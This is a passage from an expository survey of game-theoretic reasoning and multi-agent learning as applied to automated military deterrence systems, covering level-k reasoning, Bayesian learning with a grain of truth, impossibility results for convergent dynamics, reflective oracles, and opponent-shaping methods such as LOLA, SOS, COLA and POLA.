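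Coordination here depends on how level-0 generals behave. If they always hold, so does everyone else. Coordination may also break down as the game is repeated. In an experiment that Strzalecki cites from Colin Camerer's work, nobody who saw six or more messages held back in the early rounds. In later rounds, people waited for more and more messages, until the number they wanted exceeded the maximum the experiment allowed. They may have come to expect more sophisticated partners, or thought the game through more deeply themselves.

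It also matters that the messages are automatic. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) let the generals choose whether to send messages, at a cost. In one equilibrium, a single message is enough, and in another, the generals ignore all messages. *Faulty Communication* finds that the original failure persists with more realistic timing and additional players, and may persist when players choose strategically whether to communicate. Two military systems that exchange automatic acknowledgements before a joint stand-down could run into the same problem, and unlike most people, they could carry the induction through to the end.

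### Choosing how deeply to reason

One remedy for both kinds of misjudgment is to have the agent decide how deeply to reason. It takes another step only if the expected benefit exceeds the time and effort required. Suppose the first step requires 0.1 units of effort and each later step requires twice as much as the one before. If each step is worth 1 unit, the agent stops after four, because the fifth would require 1.6. If the stakes are ten times higher, it stops after seven.

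In economists' models of this kind, the agent also estimates the level at which its opponent will stop reasoning. It then acts at its own limit or one level above that estimate, whichever is lower. An agent that can reason seven steps will play at level 3 against an opponent it believes is at level 2. Its behavior can change when the stakes rise, when reasoning takes less effort, or when it revises its estimate of the opponent's level. A level measured in a low-stakes wargame may therefore be too low for a real crisis, though a tighter deadline would tend to lower the level.

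Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that AI researchers have neglected how an agent chooses its depth of reasoning. They distinguish choosing a depth from reasoning correctly at that depth, and point out that most theory-of-mind tests for language models measure only the second, because the wording of the question reveals the required depth. In an interaction, an agent has to choose the depth itself and may have to change it as evidence comes in.

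An agent that weighs the effort of a further reasoning step against its benefit can still choose badly, because it must estimate the benefit beforehand using the same opponent model that may be wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that mistakes a level-1 opponent for a level-2 opponent will judge a third step worthwhile, take it, and lose.

### Exploiting a model that may be wrong

The other remedy is to limit how much the agent relies on its model. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each action a third of the time guarantees an average payoff of zero against any opponent, so it gains nothing from a predictable one. If the model predicts paper, always playing scissors wins every round when the model is right, but loses every round to an opponent who anticipates scissors and plays rock.

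Researchers working on computer poker developed a compromise called a *restricted Nash response*. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever would hurt the agent most. It then chooses the strategy with the best expected payoff under that assumption. For a model that predicts paper, the answers are:

| Trust in the model (p) | Strategy | Payoff if the model is right | Worst case |
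|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | each action 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | scissors 2/3, paper 1/3 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | always scissors | +1 | −1 |

By dropping rock, the one action that loses to paper, the middle strategy captures two-thirds of the possible gain while risking only a third of the possible loss. The aleph agent, by contrast, relies fully on its models until they all fail and then abandons them at once.

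*Safe opponent exploitation* sets a stricter limit. The agent may depart from its safe strategy, but it may risk only what it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes against safe play. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to play at random, and every action does equally well against it. The opponent can't make a mistake that the agent gains from, so a strictly safe agent can never exploit it.

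These methods suit zero-sum games, where playing safe means little more than a missed opportunity, but they don't carry over easily to deterrence. In the standoff game, holding limits A's worst loss to 1, less than the alternative, but an opponent who knows that A always falls back on holding can press every time. In the surprise-attack game, A can lose 10 by waiting and at most 5 by striking, so the "safe" action is to strike. A system that fell back on minimax play there whenever its opponent stopped fitting its models could start a war over a single false alarm.

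## Why learning agents may fail to predict each other

When two systems face each other repeatedly, each can watch what the other does and correct its model instead of relying on reasoning alone. Over enough encounters, its predictions ought to become accurate, whatever depth of reasoning it started from. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this happens under one condition, and much of the later theory concerns how hard that condition is to meet.

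### When learning works

Kalai and Lehrer considered players who play the same game repeatedly, know their own payoffs and see every action. A strategy in this setting gives the probability of each action after every possible history, so it can include learning from that history. Each player begins with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. The player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round and always plays the best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that the prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives some weight, however small, to the opponent's true strategy.

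Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, review this result and a bound that helps explain it. If A's prior gives weight w to B's true strategy, A's expected prediction loss, summed over all encounters, is at most log(1/w). When B's strategy is deterministic, the loss in each encounter is log(1/p), where p is the probability A gave to B's actual move. If w is one in a thousand, the total loss in base-2 logarithms is at most 9.97. A loses at least 1 each time it gives B's move a probability of 50% or less, so this can happen no more than nine times, however long the series lasts. The bound holds even if B keeps changing its behavior, provided that A's prior includes the rule by which B changes.

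When every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players' forecasts of future play eventually become almost exact, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. That equilibrium may not be a good one. In the standoff game, for example, A might press and B might hold every time.

### Opponents that the prior leaves out

The condition fails easily in matching pennies, where players A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins if the choices match, and B wins otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose instead that each player assumes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, estimates the bias by counting past choices, and plays the best response to that estimate. A starts as if it had seen B choose heads 1.5 times and tails twice, and B starts as if it had seen A choose heads twice and tails 1.5 times.

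A then chooses tails 3 times, heads 7 times, tails 11 times and heads 15 times, with each later run four longer than the last. After a hundred runs, or 20,100 encounters, 50.5% of A's choices have been heads, about what a fair coin would give. But the last 399 choices were all heads. Anyone who spotted the runs could beat A almost every time. B never does, because it considers only coins with a fixed bias, and A's strategy isn't one of them. A's prior also leaves out B's actual strategy, so neither player's prior contains a grain of truth.

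Adding A's real strategy to B's prior doesn't solve the problem because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, B's best response may then change to a strategy that A's prior leaves out. If A adds that strategy, its own best response may change to one outside B's enlarged prior, and so on. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses of agents who reason about that set. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that, in many repeated games, priors that are broad in certain natural ways don't meet this requirement.

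Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, studied players who don't know each other's payoffs. They found that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on its prediction, the opponent sees the action and may change its own behavior in response, which makes the prediction wrong. In a positive fraction of encounters, the predicted probability of an action differs substantially from the true one.

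Suppose A and B play a version of matching pennies in which A values a match on heads at 1.02 and a match on tails at 1, and B doesn't know this. A is willing to randomize only if it expects B to play heads with probability 1/2.02, or about 49.5%. If it expects exactly 50%, it plays heads for certain. Once B learns to predict that, B plays tails for certain, and A's forecast of 50% is badly wrong. For both to keep randomizing, each would have to play heads with the probability that makes the other indifferent, which depends on the other's private payoffs.

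This result is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's, since in such games the players' priors can't all contain a grain of truth. It also concerns players who learn only from observed actions, so players with other information about each other might predict each other better.

### Rules meant to lead to equilibrium

Agents might adjust their mixed strategies step by step using a rule, called a *dynamic*, instead of forming beliefs. Repeatedly moving toward best responses can lead to endless cycles, but a better dynamic might reach equilibrium in every game.

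Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied *uncoupled* dynamics, in which a player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs, as when rivals conceal what they value. In 2003, they showed that a broad class of uncoupled dynamics isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game. The difficulty is easiest to see in a mixed equilibrium, where player A's probabilities depend on player B's payoffs, which A's rule can't use. In 2006, they described an uncoupled rule that reaches approximate equilibria, but it relies on chance.

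In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved an impossibility result that holds even if the players know each other's payoffs and coordinate their adjustments. The result requires only that the dynamic is continuous, involves no chance and has no memory, so the players' current mixed strategies fully determine the next ones.

Milionis and colleagues used *chain recurrence* to define where a dynamic ends up. A point is chain recurrent if the dynamic can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. They compare these nudges to an adversary manipulating a computer's rounding errors. For example, a hand might move clockwise around a dial, then slow down and stop at twelve, its only resting point. Even the smallest nudge past twelve sends the hand around again, so every point on the dial is chain recurrent. The mathematician Charles Conley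 proved that every dynamic eventually approaches its chain recurrent points. Milionis and colleagues therefore count a dynamic as converging to Nash equilibrium only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the equilibria.

They show that no dynamic can do this in the following game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens devised in 1986.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
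| **Center** | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| **Bottom** | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

The six cells in bold are equilibria. When the row player chooses top, left and right give the column player the same payoff, so the column player can shift gradually from one to the other, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium. Ties like this one link all six cells, so the equilibria form a closed loop. This loop surrounds a hole, but the set of all strategy pairs has no holes. A continuous dynamic therefore can't draw the whole set onto the loop, much as nobody can shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it. This means that from some starting points, play doesn't converge to an equilibrium.

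Settling for approximate equilibria doesn't help. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The approximation thickens the loop, but the hole remains for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Small changes to the payoffs don't close the hole either, so randomly chosen payoffs would produce such a game with positive probability, though perhaps a very small one.

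The theorem is narrower than it sounds. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that the game used in the original proof depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no games have, and that the theorem requires a strong form of convergence. If each starting point only has to lead to some equilibrium, a trivial dynamic works in every game, in which players pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. But they can follow that rule only if they already know the equilibrium.

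Biggar and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is computation. The direction of a single step under the trivial rule identifies a line that contains an equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. A fast way to compute the step would therefore give a fast way to find equilibria, and most computer scientists think no fast method exists in general. A second, more elaborate family of convergent dynamics faces a similar obstacle.

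The paper conjectures that if each step of any convergent dynamic were easy to compute in every game, equilibria would be easy to find, even if the dynamic itself took astronomically many steps to converge. It comes close to proving this for dynamics with an easily computed measure of progress, but leaves the general conjecture open. It also shows that the usual method of proof, which treats the dynamic as a black box and queries it, is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

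### What the theorems leave open

Learning can still settle in particular games. Researchers have found dynamics that converge in two-player zero-sum games and in games where one player has only two actions. In the surprise-attack game, two systems that estimate each other by counting will wait forever if both start with estimates below one in six. The theorem of Milionis and colleagues also doesn't apply to learning rules that use chance or memory.

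Average play may converge even when day-to-day play doesn't, as in matching pennies. In the standoff game, these averages can hide frequent collisions. Suppose two identical systems estimate how often the other presses by counting its past moves, and each starts as if it had seen one press in two encounters. Both hold nine times, which lowers their estimates to 1 in 11. That is below the 10% threshold, so both press in the tenth encounter and collide. The estimates rise, both hold nine more times, and they collide again in the twentieth. Each system presses in 10% of encounters, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they always press together, so collisions are ten times as common as in that equilibrium.

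Learning may also lead to a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal gives each player a private recommendation and neither can gain by departing from it. In the standoff game, a coin toss could decide who presses each time, so the systems would never collide. Many learning rules are designed to reach a weaker version, the *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by ignoring the signal and committing in advance to a single action. These rules minimize *regret*, the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single action every time.

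Regret minimization rules out the collisions in every tenth encounter, because each system averages −1 with them and would have averaged −0.1 by always holding. But a coarse correlated equilibrium of the standoff game can still include a collision in one of every nineteen encounters. Milionis and colleagues warn that guarantees about averages can be met even when play is cyclic or chaotic.

Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, propose forecasting where play ends up instead of assuming that it reaches a Nash equilibrium. They draw an arrow from one outcome to another whenever a single player could make that switch without lowering their own payoff. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of outcomes in which the arrows lead from any outcome to any other, but never out of the set. In matching pennies, all four outcomes form one sink. The standoff game has two sinks, each a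 single outcome with one side pressing and the other holding. Hakim and colleagues can find the sinks quickly even in large games and calculate how likely play is to end in each.

Their model includes small random shocks, which would eventually push two identical systems out of sync. Two copies of deterministic software have no such shocks unless somebody adds them.

### Agents that can contain each other

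Bayesian learners still need a set of possible opponents that includes agents like themselves. Simulation can't supply this set, because if A's program runs B's to see what it will do, and B's runs A's, neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, add that a perfect predictor of programs would create a paradox, because a program could use it to look up its own predicted output and return the opposite.

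Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs, including those that query the device themselves. Each query is whether the chance that a given program outputs 1 is above some number p. A *reflective oracle* answers correctly if the chance is above or below p, but may answer at random if the chance is exactly p. Consider a program that queries whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one-half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a chance of exactly one-half, so the random answer is allowed. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player likewise chooses heads half the time. Fallenstein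 and colleagues proved that an oracle can answer all such queries consistently.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives each agent a prior over the set of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can produce. The agent can use the same oracle to compute its best response, so the set already includes the agent itself, and nobody has to keep adding strategies to it. In Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the result covers opponents just as powerful as the agent.

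Leike and colleagues also covered games whose rules the agents don't know. In these games, the agents use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues (2025) cover both known and unknown games in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, and use the same tools to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

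No real computer can implement a reflective oracle. A program can approximate the answers of some of these oracles increasingly well, but it cannot compute when an approximation is good enough.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues built on this work with agents that predict their own actions as well as the opponent's. Each agent has a prior over *universes* that include both itself and the opponent, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent treats its own choice as outside the world it models. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so an action it considers taking is also evidence about the opponent. If A thinks that B may be running the same software, then when A considers pressing, it expects B to press too. This is *evidential* reasoning, which causal decision theorists reject because A's choice doesn't cause B's.

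Such agents come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium* in a repeated game if their priors contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are correlated with the opponent's, and those beliefs match what actually happens. An agent that considers deviating may expect the opponent to deviate as well, whereas a player in a Nash equilibrium takes the opponent's strategy as fixed.

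The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always the best response, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents who play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are identical.

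Suppose two agents each think there is a 10% chance that the other is a copy. If it isn't a copy, they expect an unrelated opponent that has a 5% chance of always defecting and otherwise chooses at random with equal odds each round. Cooperation is worthwhile once the other agent seems more likely than not to be a copy. Both agents defect at first, and each round of identical behavior raises their estimate of the chance that the other is a copy. After four rounds this estimate passes 50%, and they cooperate from then on. If it had started below about 4.8%, they would have defected forever.

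The same reasoning can make mutual holding stable in the standoff game, even though it is never a Nash equilibrium there. Suppose A expects any unrelated opponent to hold. Pressing then gains 1 against an unrelated opponent but loses 10 against a copy, which would press too. A therefore holds whenever it thinks the chance of facing a copy is above one in eleven. But as long as both sides hold, A gets no evidence about what would happen if it pressed. If B is an unrelated system that has learned that A always holds, B will press.

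The proofs require each agent's beliefs to give some probability to every possible history, because otherwise the agent couldn't evaluate actions it never expects to take. To secure a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues also use ideal agents that no computer could run. These agents all consult the same oracle, and its consistent answers in effect coordinate them in advance. Practical approximations such as neural networks would probably lack a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much worse the predictions would then be. Rival militaries are very unlikely to agree to share an oracle, although their systems might resemble each other if they came from similar base models.

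### A deterrent that has to hold every day

Most of the positive results concern the long run, but deterrence has to work in every encounter. A learner with a grain of truth may make at most nine bad predictions, but they can come at any time, and one of them could start a war. Good averages aren't very reassuring either, as the collisions between the two identical systems showed.

The rivals may also never interact long enough to learn to predict each other. Serious crises are rare, and a software update can replace the opponent that a system has spent years studying. Unless the system's prior allowed for the update, its past observations may be of little use in predicting the new opponent.

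Agents that do settle into stable behavior toward each other may be relying on a false belief. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that learn their payoffs from experience and have a *dogmatic* belief that any change in behavior would be catastrophic. Such an agent never changes its behavior, so it never finds out whether the belief is true. They prove that, with suitable beliefs of this kind, any fixed behavior can be a subjective equilibrium. A bluff could therefore deter an attack indefinitely, but two rivals could also stay on high alert forever, each wrongly convinced that standing down would invite an attack.

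The usual remedy is exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries an action it doesn't think is best. Thompson sampling is one way to do this. Meulemans and colleagues caution that such experiments can be unsafe and may even incapacitate the agent. A side could test whether standing down is safe by lowering its alert level a little, but it has no comparably safe way to test whether the other side would retaliate against an attack.

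## Learners that shape their opponents: LOLA and its corrections

If system A knows that system B adjusts its behavior after every encounter, A can try to act in ways that make B's next adjustment favor A. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA, and much of the later work corrects its faults.

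LOLA builds on the *naive learner*, which improves its own payoff while treating the opponent as fixed. Suppose A's strategy depends on one adjustable number, θ_A, and B's on another, θ_B. A's expected payoff is V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A naive A calculates the slope of V_A with respect to θ_A, then changes θ_A slightly in the direction that increases V_A. B does the same for its own payoff, V_B. Each agent's change alters the slope of the other's payoff, but neither agent takes this into account.

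A LOLA learner climbs V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), its payoff after B's next step. It assumes that B is naive, so the predicted step is

Δθ_B = η × ∂V_B/∂θ_B

Here η is the *look-ahead rate*, the step size that A attributes to B. B's slope depends on θ_A, so A can change B's step by changing θ_A. For a small predicted step, the slope that A climbs has three parts:

∂V_A/∂θ_A + Δθ_B × ∂²V_A/∂θ_A∂θ_B + ∂Δθ_B/∂θ_A × ∂V_A/∂θ_B

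The first part is the naive slope. The middle part, the anticipation term, corrects that slope for B's next step. The last part, the shaping term, multiplies the effect of A's change on B's step by the effect of B's step on A's payoff, so it pushes A toward changes that make B learn something useful to A. The original LOLA left out the anticipation term, but later versions usually include it. With many parameters, the same formula is written with vectors and matrices.

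### Damping a spiral

The xy game, which Wen and colleagues used to motivate PR2, shows what the two extra terms do. A picks x and loses xy, while B picks y and gains xy. If both are naive learners with step size α, A changes x by −αy and B changes y by αx. Each round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α², so (x, y) spirals outward however small α is.

A LOLA learner in A's place predicts that B will raise y by αx, so its predicted loss is x(y + αx), or xy + αx². The αx² term penalizes any nonzero x, because B's next step will exploit it. The slope of the predicted loss is y + 2αx, with anticipation and shaping each contributing αx. B's calculation is symmetric, so both agents' steps include a pull toward zero. The table shows the result for a pair that starts at a distance of 1 and takes steps with α = 0.5.

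| Terms that both agents use | Each round multiplies x² + y² by | Distance after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Naive only | 1 + α² | 3.05 |
| Naive and shaping (original LOLA) | 1 − α² + α⁴ | 0.35 |
| All three | 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴ | 0.03 |

The damping fails if the steps are too large. With all three terms, the correction overshoots once α exceeds about 0.87, and the agents spiral outward again.

### The results of 2017

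Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. In each round, both agents received −1 if they both cooperated and −2 if they both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received −3. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent could therefore learn *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. They also tested LOLA on repeated matching pennies. The table gives averages over 50 training runs.

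| | Tit-for-tat play, prisoner's dilemma | Average payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Equilibrium play, matching pennies | Standard deviation of payoff, matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% | 0.37 |
| Two LOLA learners | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |

These agents could calculate every slope exactly. LOLA agents that had to estimate the slopes from sampled play still played tit-for-tat 66.4% of the time and averaged −1.17.

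The shaping term explains the cooperation. If A's behavior doesn't depend on what B does, B's gradient favors defection. If A cooperates more after B cooperates than after B defects, B has a reason to learn to cooperate, which benefits A. The shaping term includes this benefit, which naive learning leaves out because it arrives only after B has changed.

A LOLA learner paired with a naive one earned −1.28, and the naive learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired with each other. Switching from naive learning to LOLA therefore raised a learner's reward whichever method its opponent used.

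Foerster and colleagues also built a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent is a LOLA learner. Against a LOLA learner it earned −1.17, compared with −1.04 for first-order LOLA. Against a naive learner it earned −1.46, compared with −1.28. The extra order lowered its payoff even when its assumption was correct. They took this as a hopeful sign that shapers would not be drawn into an arms race of ever higher orders. However, the evidence came from one game, and they warned that an adversary with a broader search method might still exploit LOLA.

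### Two riders who both push

A LOLA learner resembles a level-1 player because it assumes its opponent is a naive, or level-0, learner. That assumption is right against a naive opponent but wrong when two LOLA learners play each other. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) devised the tandem game in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* to show the harm this error can cause.

Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways. A pedals with force x and B with force y, and a negative number means pedaling backward. To move together they need x and y to roughly cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forward. Their losses are

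L_A = (x + y)² − 2x and L_B = (x + y)² − 2y

Naive learners stop wherever x + y = 1, since neither can then reduce its loss by a small change of its own. Their losses there average zero. If A is a LOLA learner, it does not stop there. It calculates that raising x by 1 will make B's next step lower by 2α, so raising x should lead B to reduce y. This works if B is naive, but if B is also a LOLA learner, it makes the same calculation, and A and B both raise their values.

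They come to rest where

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

With α = 0.1 this is 4/3, and the average loss is 4/9. LOLA learners reached that loss in 300 training runs. As α approaches one-quarter, the resting point goes to infinity. Letcher and colleagues call the behavior "arrogant" because each agent expects the other to comply.

### Shaping with a brake

The shaping term causes the fault. At a point where naive learners would stop, B's predicted step is zero, so the anticipation term is also zero. But the shaping term depends on how B's step would change if A moved, and that change usually isn't zero.

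An agent can drop the shaping term and keep the other two. Letcher and colleagues call this variant LookAhead and credit it to Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser in 2010. LookAhead takes B's next step as given, which is realistic because B can't see A's new parameters until the following round. Its learners stay at the resting points of the tandem game, but they mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

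Stable opponent shaping, or SOS, starts from LookAhead and adds the shaping term multiplied by a weight p between 0 and 1. At every step, the agents recalculate p, keeping it small enough that the combined step never points against LookAhead's direction and shrinking it toward zero near a point where naive learners would stop. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did. In the tandem game, its losses averaged zero.

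Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a *stable fixed point* if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. A stable fixed point is roughly a resting point from which small disturbances don't grow. The guarantee doesn't cover distant starting points, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem of Milionis and colleagues.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) reports simulations of the tandem game in which two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. The reason is easiest to see when LOLA plays against pure LookAhead. With α = 0.1, the LOLA rider ends up raising its force by about 0.023 per step, and the LookAhead rider lowers its own by the same amount, indefinitely. The people who deploy the agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when choosing an algorithm,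 and Hutter expects competitors to choose LOLA unless they coordinate.

### Predictions that agree with each other

Another repair corrects LOLA's mistaken assumption about its opponent. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) studies a hierarchy of learning rules in which order 0 is the naive learner, order 1 is LOLA, and each higher order assumes an opponent one order below. This is the level-k construction with learning rules in place of actions. If the rules converge as the order rises, then under mild conditions the limit is *consistent*, meaning that each agent's rule is correct given the rule the other actually uses.

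Whether the ladder converges depends on the look-ahead rate. In the tandem game with a rate of 1 and both riders starting at zero, a naive learner's first step is 2, a LOLA learner's is 6, and the next two orders take steps of 14 and 30. Willi and colleagues measured how far each order's rule was from being consistent. At a rate of 0.1, this error fell from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at order six, but at a rate of 1 it rose from 128 to 131,072. Their recursion gives 0.375 as the limit for convergence in this game. In a version of Chicken, the limit lay between 0.01 and 0.05. Iteration on the alert levels in the strait likewise converged only if each side reacted weakly enough to the other.

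COLA, short for consistent LOLA, avoids the ladder by training two neural networks, one per player, to produce updates that are correct responses to each other. This resembles the search for an equilibrium. COLA found such updates even at look-ahead rates where the ladder diverged. In the zero-sum xy game, the consistent rule converges at any look-ahead rate, while LOLA and SOS diverge at any rate above 1.

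Willi and colleagues proved that making learners consistent isn't enough to prevent the overshoot in the tandem game, though researchers had suspected that inconsistency caused it. With a rate of 0.1, their formulas give a consistent pair that settles at x + y = 1.17, with an average loss of 0.2. That is less than half of what two LOLA learners lose, but two naive learners would average zero. Each rider predicts the other correctly, but both still push too hard, probably because a consistent agent, like the anticipating agents that collided in the standoff game, plans as though its opponent could see its move and react.

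Consistency also allows more than one pair of rules. At a look-ahead rate of 1, one consistent pair takes the riders straight to x + y = 2, and another moves them further from rest with every step. Repeated training runs of COLA tended to find similar rules, but the definition of consistency doesn't guarantee this. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma at a high look-ahead rate, COLA came close to the best total payoff with a noisy version of tit-for-tat. At a low rate, every method compared ended in mutual defection.

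### The same policy written in different numbers

LOLA's outcome also depends on how a programmer represents a policy. Suppose one program stores the log-odds of cooperating as θ, while another stores half that value and doubles it before use. Both can express the same policies, but with the same step size, one update moves the log-odds four times as far in the second program. This affects both the LOLA learner's own step and the step it predicts for its opponent.

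*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) replaced the five numbers that define a policy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with an equivalent set. With the original numbers and some tuning, LOLA always found tit-for-tat, but it never did with the new ones. When neural networks represented the policies, LOLA often learned to defect unconditionally.

Zhao and colleagues' alternative, POLA, measures the size of a step by how much the agent's behavior changes. An agent picks the policy that scores best after the opponent's predicted response, minus a penalty for moving far from its current behavior, and assumes the opponent chooses the same way. Two programs that behave identically then receive identical updates, if the best choice is unique. Computing the update exactly is usually impractical, so they approximate it with many small steps, which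 requires a lot of simulated play.

In a prisoner's dilemma where the networks received the whole history as input, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that always defected. LOLA agents cooperated much less consistently. POLA and COLA correct different flaws in LOLA, so POLA still doesn't make the two agents' assumptions consistent, and COLA still depends on how the policies are represented.

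### What a shaper has to know

A needs B's payoffs, parameters and learning rule to compute the shaping term. Foerster and colleagues relaxed one of these requirements by letting agents estimate the opponent's parameters from its actions. They tested this in the Coin Game, where a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their color. When LOLA agents had direct access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own color. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters, not far above the 50% expected from collecting coins indiscriminately. Having to estimate the opponent hurt POLA less, because it can use any representation of the opponent that fits the opponent's behavior.

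*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists two more limits of LOLA: its estimates of higher-order derivatives are noisy, and it focuses on the opponent's next step. Other methods plan across many of the opponent's updates. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models. The same paper describes Advantage Alignment, a later method that reweights ordinary updates by estimates of how much each action benefits the two sides.

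In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a network discover its own learning rule. They trained it over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, initially with 40% against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners, and the rest against opponents that nearly always chose the same action. In use, the rule needs only its own payoffs and what happened in play, not access to the opponent's policy or parameters. It had the highest average score in tournaments covering five games, including Chicken, against methods that had such access. However, its designers chose the learning rules of the opponents it trained against, and a military rival's rule might resemble none of them.

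### When each side can see how the other decides

Hutter asked whether shapers would do better if they could predict each other's decisions as well as each other's learning. In his experiments, agent A chooses by simulating agent B's response to it, and that simulation requires simulating A in turn. He ends the regress by making each agent act without simulating the other at least one time in a thousand. The agents play a single round, update, and play again.

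Transparency worked well in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff was 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. Naive learners always ended up defecting, while two LOLA learners with a look-ahead rate three times their true learning rate averaged 29.8. An agent gained nothing on average by looking further ahead than its opponent.

The results were different in Chicken, where both players got 30 if they swerved and −30 if they went straight, and a player who went straight against one who swerved got 40 to the other's 0. Two naive learners split into one who always swerved and one who never did, for an average payoff of 20. With true learning rates of 1, a LOLA learner with a look-ahead rate of 3 beat one with a rate of 1 by 33.0 to 9.8. But a learner with a look-ahead rate of 10 earned 0 against one with a rate of 1, which earned 40. Agents that looked too far ahead were overthinking,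 because they relied on slopes that no longer applied by the time the opponent had moved that far.

The worst results came from the simplified formulas in the original LOLA and SOS papers, which assume a small predicted step. At high look-ahead rates, pairs of agents using these formulas both went straight and received the −30 payoff. SOS was designed to prevent arrogance, but its safeguard only keeps it from opposing LookAhead. When both players are going straight, a naive learner would back off, but LookAhead may not, because it predicts that the other player will back off first. In Willi and colleagues' Chicken game, where a crash carried a penalty of 100, the simplified LOLA and SOS also crashed at high look-ahead rates, while COLA and an exact version of LOLA swerved.

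### Threats as a form of shaping

In Hutter's version of the ultimatum game, a shaper can learn to make a threat. A proposer can split $10 evenly or keep $8, and the responder can refuse the uneven split, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder always moves toward accepting, because $2 is better than nothing. With a high enough look-ahead rate, a LOLA responder may instead learn to refuse more often. Refusing costs it $2 each time but gives the proposer a reason to learn to offer the even split. This threat isn't credible by Zagare's standard, but it works because the proposer learns from the responder's policy. An SOS responder never learns to refuse, because LookAhead always points toward accepting.

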